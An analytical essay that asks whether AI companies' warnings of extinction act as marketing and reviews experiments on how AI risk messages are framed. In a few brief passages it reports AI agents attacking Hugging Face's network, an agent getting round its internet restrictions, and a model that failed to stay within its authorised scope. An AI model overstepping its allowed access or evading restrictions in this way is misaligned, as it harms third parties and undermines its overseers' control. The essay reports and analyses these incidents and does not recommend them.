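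Defenders of the warnings point out that governments did more than compete. Britain set up its institute, and the United States followed with its own. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their largest models, California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk, and the European Union added duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems. O'Sullivan lists several of these measures as proof that speculation about the future captured policymakers, who he thinks should have dealt first with warehouse surveillance and automated weapons. Still, without the warnings, these restrictions on AI companies would probably have come later or been weaker.

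Several government measures on AI safety did not last. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and later in 2025 his administration removed "safety" from the name of the American AI institute. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name a few months earlier. Officials easily dropped the advocates' call for restraint and kept their claim that AI would be powerful, which was useful to any government that already wanted to beat China.

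## Whether executives' warnings work as sales promotion

Like officials, investors and customers can accept that AI will be powerful and ignore the call for restraint. When the head of an AI company says that its technology might kill everyone, many critics therefore regard the warning as advertising, a view called here the promotion claim.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, set out the argument that executives' warnings promote their companies. According to this argument, talk of extinction makes a company's technology seem powerful and sophisticated, which attracts researchers who want to work on something that sounds important and investors who want a share of it. It also lets executives present themselves to regulators as the only people who can manage the danger, and it can lead to burdensome rules that large firms can afford and small rivals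 can't. Finally, it draws attention away from copyright, privacy and low pay. Bristow and colleagues add that academics who give the same warning in good faith may be promoting the companies without meaning to.

The evidence cited for the claim about investors is thin. It is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, an opinion piece with no record of what any investor did. A warning could still raise a company's value in principle, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company will be worth $100 billion if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology and $2 trillion if it transforms the economy, and an investor puts the chance of transformation at 10%. The company is then worth 0.9 × $100 billion + 0.1 × $2 trillion, or $290 billion. A frightening speech persuades the investor that the chance of transformation is 20%, and that a quarter of those cases end in extinction, with the shares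 worthless. The value is now 0.8 × $100 billion + 0.15 × $2 trillion, or $380 billion. The warning has raised the value by about 31%, even though the investor also believes the part about extinction.

If the same speech leaves the investor's 10% unchanged and only adds the danger, the value falls to $240 billion. So the effect depends on whether the warning convinces investors that the technology is more powerful than they had believed. They may also ignore the danger, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too. That is one answer to the question Hoffman and Goswami (2026) asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* as the Anthropic and OpenAI listings approached.

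### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. It means criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" around the technology it attacks, according to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim. The critic accepts the seller's claims but presents them as alarming, so readers come away more convinced that the product works.

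The paper's example is emotion recognition, software that is supposed to read people's feelings from their faces. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to identify dissidents in public with great accuracy. If Congress acted on that worry, it might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants. It would also be endorsing the manufacturers' claim that the software can read emotions, which the science does not support. The paper calls such fears "wishful worries", a phrase borrowed from the historian David Brock, and contrasts them with the "actual agonies" that a faulty product causes.

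Vinsel himself applied the idea to AI in 2023, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*. He wrote that Altman's promises and the open letter calling for a pause came from opposite directions but shared "feverish visions of the future". Neither helped a manager decide whether ChatGPT was useful. Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* makes the same criticism of the letter and says the letter's central claim is evidently nonsense, since ChatGPT is a text generator and not a step towards AGI.

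The argument is weakest in its claim that the warnings are inflated. A warning is criti-hype only if it is inflated, so the label can't be used to show that it is. Vinsel was judging what businesses could reliably do with the tools of 2023, and he was mostly right about that. Someone who warns now that AI agents might break into a company's network isn't exaggerating, because OpenAI's agents did that to Hugging Face in July 2026. Extinction is still far beyond anything that has happened, so the label may fit warnings about it. The label also fits executives a little awkwardly, because Vinsel was scolding critics who believed the sales talk, whereas an executive who warns about his own product is the person selling it.

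### GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version and released a much smaller one. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was worried that the model could be used for fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

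Critics often treat OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as the original publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a "flurry of media coverage" about AI research becoming too dangerous to release. OpenAI's own post was more modest than the coverage and did not mention extinction. In it, OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the results, that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that getting a good sample took a few tries. OpenAI also said it was not sure the decision was right.

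OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model after nine months. By then a survey at Cornell had found that people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model added little danger, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had already copied the full model. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this made withholding it pointless. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment".

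OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were probably exaggerated, but it is unclear whether its warning helped attract investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after the announcement. That timing is consistent with the warning having worked as promotion, but the unredacted part of Kevin Scott's email to Satya Nadella describes his alarm at Google's language model BERT, which Google had not withheld as a danger to the public. GPT-2's writing also impressed people, and nobody can separate the attention OpenAI earned by withholding the model from the attention it would have received anyway.

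### One sentence in May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did more than a hundred professors of AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists alive. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google after criticising its language models, objected that some of the people raising the alarm had poured billions of dollars into the companies concerned.

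Signing required almost no sacrifice from the executives, because the statement named no product or company and did not call for anyone to stop doing anything. An executive who only wanted to look important and responsible would have signed it. The professors who signed had much less to sell, however, and one of them, David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had the idea of a single-sentence statement.

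Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the statement, but the next month its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". If the company had decided that fear was good for business, Nadella was undermining that strategy. The statement also brought no visible rush of money. Private investment in AI fell that year, and Microsoft had already agreed its $10 billion deal with OpenAI in January.

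### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview that could find previously unknown security flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, so they could repair their software before others got hold of such a tool.

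The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, treats the warning as a repeat of the one about GPT-2, this time with a slick video and an upcoming share sale. Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and cites studies going back to the 1940s, which found that an argument is more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people, if the speaker admits its weaknesses. An executive who volunteers that his product is dangerous sounds honest, so listeners believe the rest of what he says. She concedes that the warning is hard to judge without seeing the model.

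The case only partly resembles GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI predicted that people might misuse a text generator, which nobody could confirm in advance, whereas companies can check whether a reported security flaw exists in their own software. Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone outside the selected group, though how much it lost depends on what the group paid and how many other customers the announcement attracted. Amazon, one of the first companies allowed to use the model, was already among Anthropic's largest investors. A restricted release can be a precaution, a favour to partners and a good advertisement at the same time.

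Olson's case is stronger on jobs. In January Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. A company that buys software to save on wages could easily take that as a promise. Olson contrasts the warning with a survey of 6,000 American and European executives, published in March, in which 90% of businesses reported no effect on employment over three years. Because the warning went so far beyond the evidence and also appealed to buyers, it comes closer to hype than anything Anthropic said about Mythos.

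### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in early September, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Within days, Evan Hubinger had put the risk at more than 10%, and Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed a slower pace. Anthropic was expected to publish its prospectus within weeks.

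In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, responds directly to Coxon. He thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it, and he does not say that Coxon was lying. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end human history. He adds that people raised the same alarm in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into AI since then.

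Investment did follow the executives' warnings, but it also followed GPT-4 and the arrival of many paying customers. Serazio's own research is also evidence against the idea that the warnings work as promotion. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, with chatbots organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters. AI companies seem to leave extinction out of their advertising to the public. He could reply that investors are a different audience, which is probably the best version of his argument.

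In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) argues that executives' talk of the apocalypse is convenient whatever they believe, because it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She declines to guess what they do believe. Researchers have tested in experiments whether such talk distracts people. In Prospect, the linguist Emily Bender objects that the news treated industry insiders, whether enthusiasts or doomsayers, as the only experts. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns, also in Prospect, that rules built around "a future fantasy" would miss where the power lies.

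*AI公司频频警告人类末日* (ifeng, 2026) summarizes in Chinese a discussion in which TechCrunch journalists disagreed about whether such warnings work as publicity. Kirsten Korosec thought that disclosures about misbehaving models could amount to showing off, perhaps by accident, since nobody worries about losing control of a weak system. She suspected that investors might even value a more dangerous model more highly. Sean O'Kane replied that in the recent incidents companies seemed not to fully understand what their models were doing, which did not look like polished publicity. Anthony Ha thought "more than 10%" was a subjective guess with no calculation behind it, but he distinguished Coxon from the executives because Coxon had lost his job over his opinion.

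### Older than the companies

A cruder version of the charge, that AI companies invented the danger, is false. Katja Grace, who co-founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, was arguing about AI risk in 2009, a year before DeepMind existed, with a handful of the twenty or so people in the South Bay who worried about it. In 2016, when OpenAI had no product, she ran a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false". He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thought they were mostly desperate, because they were a few years from building something that scared them and did not believe anyone could stop the race.

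*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page that Yudkowsky and Soares published with their book, also appeals to history. It states that before OpenAI existed, "we" told Altman and Musk that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that they advised Amodei against scaling AI up before he joined OpenAI. Yudkowsky did not recall ever meeting Altman, so the warning to Altman may have come from Soares or a colleague.

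Yudkowsky and Soares care more about showing that an executive's motives are no guide to how a smart machine would behave. The danger may be real or imaginary whether or not talking about it is profitable. They are right, and their point refutes anyone who concludes from the listing that AI is harmless. But it doesn't answer Serazio or Lennard, who ask what the warnings do for the companies.

An earlier dispute about Musk also confused motive with effect. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects the accusation that he raised alarms to win the technical race or increase sales, because he had donated $10 million to safety research two years before anyone accused him. The donation is good evidence that he was worried, but he could still benefit from the attention his warnings drew, and by 2023 he was running an AI company.

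The economist Noah Smith doubts that the pitch works at all. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a salesman whose microwave oven cooks food perfectly but leaves the family unable to work and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race, the odds that Altman and Amodei have given for AI. Smith still considers the extinction warning "by far the less insane part" of the pitch. He believes the fears are sincere, and he interprets the warning as each laboratory's claim that its AI is less likely to kill people than a rival's, which could well appeal to the public. He is more scornful of telling customers that they will become economically useless.

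### Looking for the buyers

If warnings of danger attracted investment, some investor should have said so, but none seems to have stated publicly that a company was worth more because its systems might kill people. The closest statement is Brockman's from 2018, that people had a very large appetite for investing if they thought AGI might arrive within ten years. He was describing the effect of how soon AGI might arrive, not of how dangerous it might be.

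Peck (2026) called the potential for an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish" in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, published shortly before Anthropic's listing. Her headline is a weaker claim. Investors who don't worry about a danger may think it won't happen, and they aren't necessarily paying more for shares because of it.

Share prices also don't show whether the warnings work as promotion. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September alarm, but DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity."* (2026) reports that two months later Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Interest rates, oil prices and Anthropic's enormous revenue growth all contributed to these movements, and the warnings might have had no effect on either.

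Experiments on other products show that a warning can attract people. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published research in which warning labels made people more interested in watching violent television programmes, an effect they called forbidden fruit. The finding applies better to curiosity about a withheld model like GPT-2, which people wanted to try partly because they couldn't, than to buying shares. A violent film takes only an evening to watch, and some viewers want the violence, whereas investors don't want extinction. A pension fund also has analysts and lawyers to vet its investments, and a duty to its members. The labels also differed from executives' warnings in that they came from someone other than the seller.

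### Who gains by dismissing the danger

The companies with the most to sell are mostly not the ones that talk most about AI's dangers, which suggests that danger is not good advertising. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes nearly all the chips that train large models, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work, and that he had never worried about it. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's market value rose about eightfold, to $3.4 trillion. Jeff Bezos has called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. According to the journalist Cade Metz, when Mark Zuckerberg first met Elon Musk in 2014, Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

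Executives therefore have a commercial motive to reassure as well as to alarm. Critics who discount Amodei's fears because he sells AI should discount Huang's calm for the same reason. Zuckerberg's request is especially revealing because he made it in private and expected the warnings to bring regulation that would hurt his business.

The claim that executives use fear to bring about rules that shut out small competitors has a similar problem. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, the first serious attempt in America to regulate the makers of the largest models. A company with that aim might have welcomed a bill on catastrophic risk. Critics can answer that the companies wanted credit for asking for rules but did not want to be bound by them. Altman's shift from proposing licences in 2023 to calling pre-release approval disastrous in 2025 fits that answer well.

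Altman's record is the best evidence for the charge that executives' warnings work as sales promotion. In June 2015, while he was helping to start OpenAI, he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world but that there would be "great companies" first. In 2023, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, he gave Congress a list of concerns, from privacy to cybersecurity, that left out the threat to humanity's existence he had described in 2015. By November he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct and that "we're heading towards the best world ever". His 2024 essay on the coming "intelligence age" doesn't mention extinction.

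Altman may have used fear of AI to attract Musk's money and a staff of idealists, then dropped it once he had a product. He may instead have been sincere in 2015 and later found that lawyers, investors and regulators disliked such talk, or he may have changed his mind as the models proved fairly obedient. In each case, he talked less about extinction as he raised more money, which counts against the idea that the billions after ChatGPT were a response to his warnings. Fear could have helped OpenAI most in 2015 and 2016, when it was competing with Google's offers for recruits and had nothing else to show them. Altman returned to the subject in September 2026, when he agreed that the industry should slow down.

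### Acts that cost something

Talk is cheap, so it makes sense to ask what the companies gave up.

| Date | Warning | Danger named | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Publication of the full model, for nine months |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement | Extinction | Nothing |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | General sales of the model |
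| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | A model exceeding its authority | The planned October release |

The record partly supports the critics. Warning about extinction required no sacrifice from the companies. Their expensive decisions concerned more ordinary dangers, and nobody at these companies has yet made one because a particular product might end the world.

The events of summer and autumn 2026 are harder to explain as promotion. In August the Axios article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported a two-week pause in the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had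 dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Two weeks is a short delay, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. Shelving a flagship model in such a competitive market is a real sacrifice. But OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked another company, so it had good reasons for caution unrelated to extinction, including lawsuits, investigators and customers who want software that follows instructions. The decisions show that OpenAI took a control problem seriously, but they are weaker evidence that its leaders believe humanity is at risk.

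OpenAI's disclosures weaken the simplest form of the charge that executives' warnings are sales promotion. To advertise a dangerous product well, a company has to present the product as immensely powerful and itself as able to handle it. OpenAI's disclosures suggested that it could not handle its model, at least for now, which gives other companies a reason to hesitate before letting the model access their files. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was much closer to good advertising, because it presented a frightening ability together with a plan for managing it.

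### A sincere warning can still sell

Much of this dispute is unproductive because the two sides are arguing about different things. Grace, Krueger and Smith defend the sincerity of the people who give warnings, and on the whole their arguments are stronger. Serazio, Korosec, and Bristow and colleagues make a claim about the warnings' effects, which could be true even if the warnings are sincere. For example, a surgeon who honestly tells a patient that an operation is risky and that few people can perform it also unintentionally advertises their own skill.

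Intention still matters in judging the speaker. Amodei could escape the suspicion of marketing only by keeping his estimate of the danger to himself, which would give his critics and shareholders a much stronger reason to complain. It is more reasonable to ask whether he says the same thing to investors, customers and legislators, and whether he accepts the consequences. By that standard, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause counts against him more than any speech about extinction does.

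When warnings benefit a company, they are more likely to help it recruit staff than raise capital. Investors can look at revenue figures, but a young researcher who fears AI and wants to do something about it has few places to work, so a laboratory whose leaders share that fear is attractive. OpenAI told readers who cared about the implications of such systems that it was hiring, both at the end of its announcement that it was withholding GPT-2 and at the end of its announcement that it was releasing the full model.

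## How risk messages are framed, and what experiments show

If a sincere warning can help a company recruit, advocates have to consider its wording as well as its truth. Framing is the choice of which features of an issue to stress. An advocate who fears AI can talk about a machine that escapes control, a race with China or a few companies with too much power, and each may lead the listener to a different conclusion. Researchers have tested some of these messages, mostly on the general public. Advocates disagree about which premises to stop repeating: that AI will be powerful, that it is near, or that somebody will build it anyway.

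### A race with China

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested whether messages about an AI race make people support taking part in it. They surveyed 2,000 American adults, whom the polling firm YouGov matched to the population by gender, age, race and education. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, helped pay for the survey.

Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A comparison group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read a short news article:

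- a senior national security official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and said that AI should serve all people

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

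Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed respondents' answers, reducing their support for military investment. The size of the effect is unclear. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter with the detailed results, reports a 27% fall, but the center's summary of the same survey says that support "slightly decreases". The 27% may mean 0.27 of a step on the answer scale, which would be a slight decrease. The result could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and if no article had any effect, at least one comparison would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time.

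The security official's article did not raise support for investment, though people who think that talk of a race encourages racing might have expected it to. The experiment can't show how being told that a race was beginning affected support, because the comparison group had read that too.

Many respondents saw no conflict between investing and cooperating, and answers to the two statements were almost unrelated. The American government acted similarly in 2026, when it discussed AI safety with Beijing while tightening its controls on chips.

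### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of AI risk advocacy often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

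Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about immediate harms such as bias, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A fourth group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

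The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. "Uncertain" means that the effect looked significant by itself but not after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had preregistered 69, and three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
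| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | – | +0.25 on a 5-point scale; +0.31 on a 10-point scale, uncertain |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | – | +0.12 on a 5-point scale, uncertain; no clear effect on a 10-point scale |
| How serious immediate harms would be | – | −0.42 on a 10-point scale, just short of significance | No clear effect |
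| How likely immediate harms are | – | +0.36 on a 10-point scale, uncertain | No clear effect |

The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which did not appear in the larger third study. Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts that this is evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. That reservation is fair, because a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two problems, even if a person can worry about both.

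The first row is more relevant to whether warnings help create enthusiasm for AI. Reading five headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This supports one link in the chain from warning to investment, the claim that warnings change beliefs, at least for the belief that AI could be dangerous. In the second study, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people how powerful they thought AI was, which is closer to the question, but they did not discuss the answers in the main article. They did not ask whether participants wanted to build AI or buy shares in AI companies.

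### Support for regulation and a halt

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people to see which could best mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to action themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

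They offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first is the weakest, because Many Labs 4, a large collaboration of psychology laboratories, failed to reproduce a classic experiment on how people react to reminders of death. The third fits the search data that Trippenbach and colleagues present. Although the public had been hearing about extinction for more than two years, hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

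*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it did move the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. By this reasoning, warnings about AI should work better after something has gone wrong.

That may have begun to happen in summer 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August, who reacted moment by moment to messages about AI. The sequence that worked with all of them began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and then to future catastrophe. Because participants were not randomly assigned to different messages, the results show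 that the sequence can work but not how much the Hugging Face example added.

The emotional tone of a message also affects people's views on AI. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about AI raised people's sense of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A hopeful message did more to raise support for regulation, partly because it persuaded people that regulation could work. An advocate who wants a pause might therefore choose a different tone from one who wants regulation.

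Opinion polls look more favourable to the extinction message than Trippenbach's test does. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, often climate change. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% want an immediate pause in advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% want slow, heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns for such measures. The two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have endorsed both, and the results don't separate supporters of a halt from supporters of a slower pace.

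The polls and the message test are compatible. People will agree with a grave statement about AI when a pollster reads it to them, but they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people judge policy packages with randomly varied features so researchers can tell which features matter to them. On average, respondents in seven countries, including the United States and China, favoured safety over innovation and international over national regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. Warnings that make AI seem riskier might therefore increase support for regulation, although people who already favour regulation may also be more inclined to see AI as risky.

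On national investment, Zhang and Dafoe's experiment is the main evidence, and it concerned only military AI in 2018.

### Whom the experiments leave out

No published experiment seems to have tested these messages on investors or founders. This is a serious gap, because the founding claim is about a few dozen of them.

At least one study has tested messages about AI on officials. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment, run with a think tank, in which the researchers emailed the offices of more than 7,300 American state legislators. The emails told a story about AI, gave expert information or only described the organisation, and they stressed either technological competition or ethics. Stories engaged legislators as much as expert information did. But the researchers measured engagement by who clicked on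 links and who registered for or attended a webinar, which doesn't show whether someone who has read about competition will vote for safety rules or for a bigger supercomputer.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about other technologies, part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention AGI. The survey was designed to compare experts' reactions to arguments for safety, not to test whether any of them wanted to build faster afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk that March. People who choose to attend such a talk resemble the Singularity Summit's audience more than a YouGov panel does, but the survey covered a single event and had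 no comparison group.

Even with a perfect sample, researchers would have trouble detecting founders, because experiments measure averages. A warning might make most readers slightly more cautious but inspire one in 10,000 to start a laboratory. If researchers showed it to 1,200 people, there would be an 89% chance that the group included no such reader. The experiment would then show only the increased caution, even though one founder might affect the world far more than all the other readers.

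For the same reason, these experiments can't settle an argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The paper considers the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and suggests a simpler sequence in which ChatGPT attracted the money and fast development then made people worry. This explanation fits the years after 2022 but not the earliest funding of DeepMind and OpenAI.

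### Five answers to the problem

Advocates and critics have proposed at least five ways to talk about AI. They differ in which premises they leave standing.

| Advice | AI will be immensely powerful | It is near | Someone will build it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say less about power | Keeps, with less emphasis | Keeps | Mostly keeps |
| Ask for a halt | Keeps | Keeps as a possibility | Rejects |
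| Ask for a slower pace | Keeps | Keeps | Mostly keeps |
| Treat AI as a normal technology | Keeps as slow change, rejects superintelligence | Rejects | Rejects |
| Lead with present harms | Sets aside for machines, stresses for companies | Sets aside | Rejects |

### Saying less about power

In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog about which messages were worth spreading. He was wary of saying only that AI will be enormously powerful, because people who hear just that may see AI as a competition and want to build it first. He did not recommend silence, but he preferred messages that are hard to separate from the danger, for instance that a badly designed AI would threaten everyone, including whoever built it, or that a system might deceive the people testing it.

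Zhang and Dafoe's results fit this advice fairly well, since the article about catastrophic war lowered support for military investment. But nobody seems to have tested whether people who are told "AI will be powerful" and people who are told "AI will be powerful and dangerous" differ in wanting to build it.

In practice it is very hard to describe the dangers of AI without also describing its power. After reading a few headlines, Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Karnofsky's advice also came late. ChatGPT was already a success when he published it, so companies no longer needed advocates to tell the world that AI was important. The advice would have been most useful before 2015, when a small number of readers were deciding what to do with the idea. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

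### Asking for a halt

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the best-known request to stop, an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Musk signed although he had set up xAI that month. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and a week later he argued in TIME for shutting everything down.

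His institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this its strategy in 2024, when it moved most of its effort from technical research to policy and communications. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted the major powers to agree to stop developing frontier systems worldwide, and decided to say so plainly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies this strategy in its title. The word "anyone" is aimed at founders who accept that AGI is dangerous but make an exception for their own team. If no team can control AGI, no company gains by building it first, and there is no reason to prefer one laboratory to another.

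The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement is milder. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon. By then Meta had named a division after superintelligence, so the proposed ban covered something companies openly said they were building. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached consensus, and a company could claim that its next model fell short of superintelligence.

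The case for a halt has to overcome the premise that an AI race is inevitable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries might accept a moratorium out of self-interest, because the more harm they expect from uncontrolled AI, the more room there is to cooperate. On this view, warnings help make a halt possible, but the paper concedes that greater concern doesn't necessarily change policy. It cites 2023 polls in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about extinction and about 60% supported the six-month pause. These were different questions, but the gap suggests that many supporters of the pause had reasons other than extinction.

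Asking for a halt makes the speaker's wishes unmistakable, but readers can still accept a warning's premises without its conclusion, as many founders and investors have done for twenty years. The experiments also disagree most here. The fearful message raised support for a pause, but existential risk was the weakest theme in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who single out the book's title as likely to make people defensive.

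The right message may depend on the audience. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that talk of extinction can persuade politicians. The campaign group ControlAI used it, with a team of three, to get more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. But the post argues that talking about extinction is the wrong way to build public pressure. Parliamentarians give up little by supporting a campaign, so their support shows little more than a willingness to be associated with the warning.

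Other groups are trying to reach the public anyway. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on a Berkeley event where video creators who normally cover romance novels, climate change or tech tips learned how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. As people retell that message, they may drop the call to stop building the technology but keep the description of how astonishing it is.

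### Asking for a slower pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" both called for pacing the development of advanced AI. Amodei proposed that laboratories admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its speed, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for its rivals.

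This message leaves all three premises nearly intact. People who use it accept that powerful AI is coming soon and that companies like Anthropic will build it, and question only the pace. That makes it the easiest message for a laboratory to adopt, and the easiest to agree with without changing anything. Outsiders can see whether a company has stopped training models, but can't easily tell whether it is training them more slowly than it otherwise would. Anthropic's huge spending commitments also give it a strong reason not to slow down for long.

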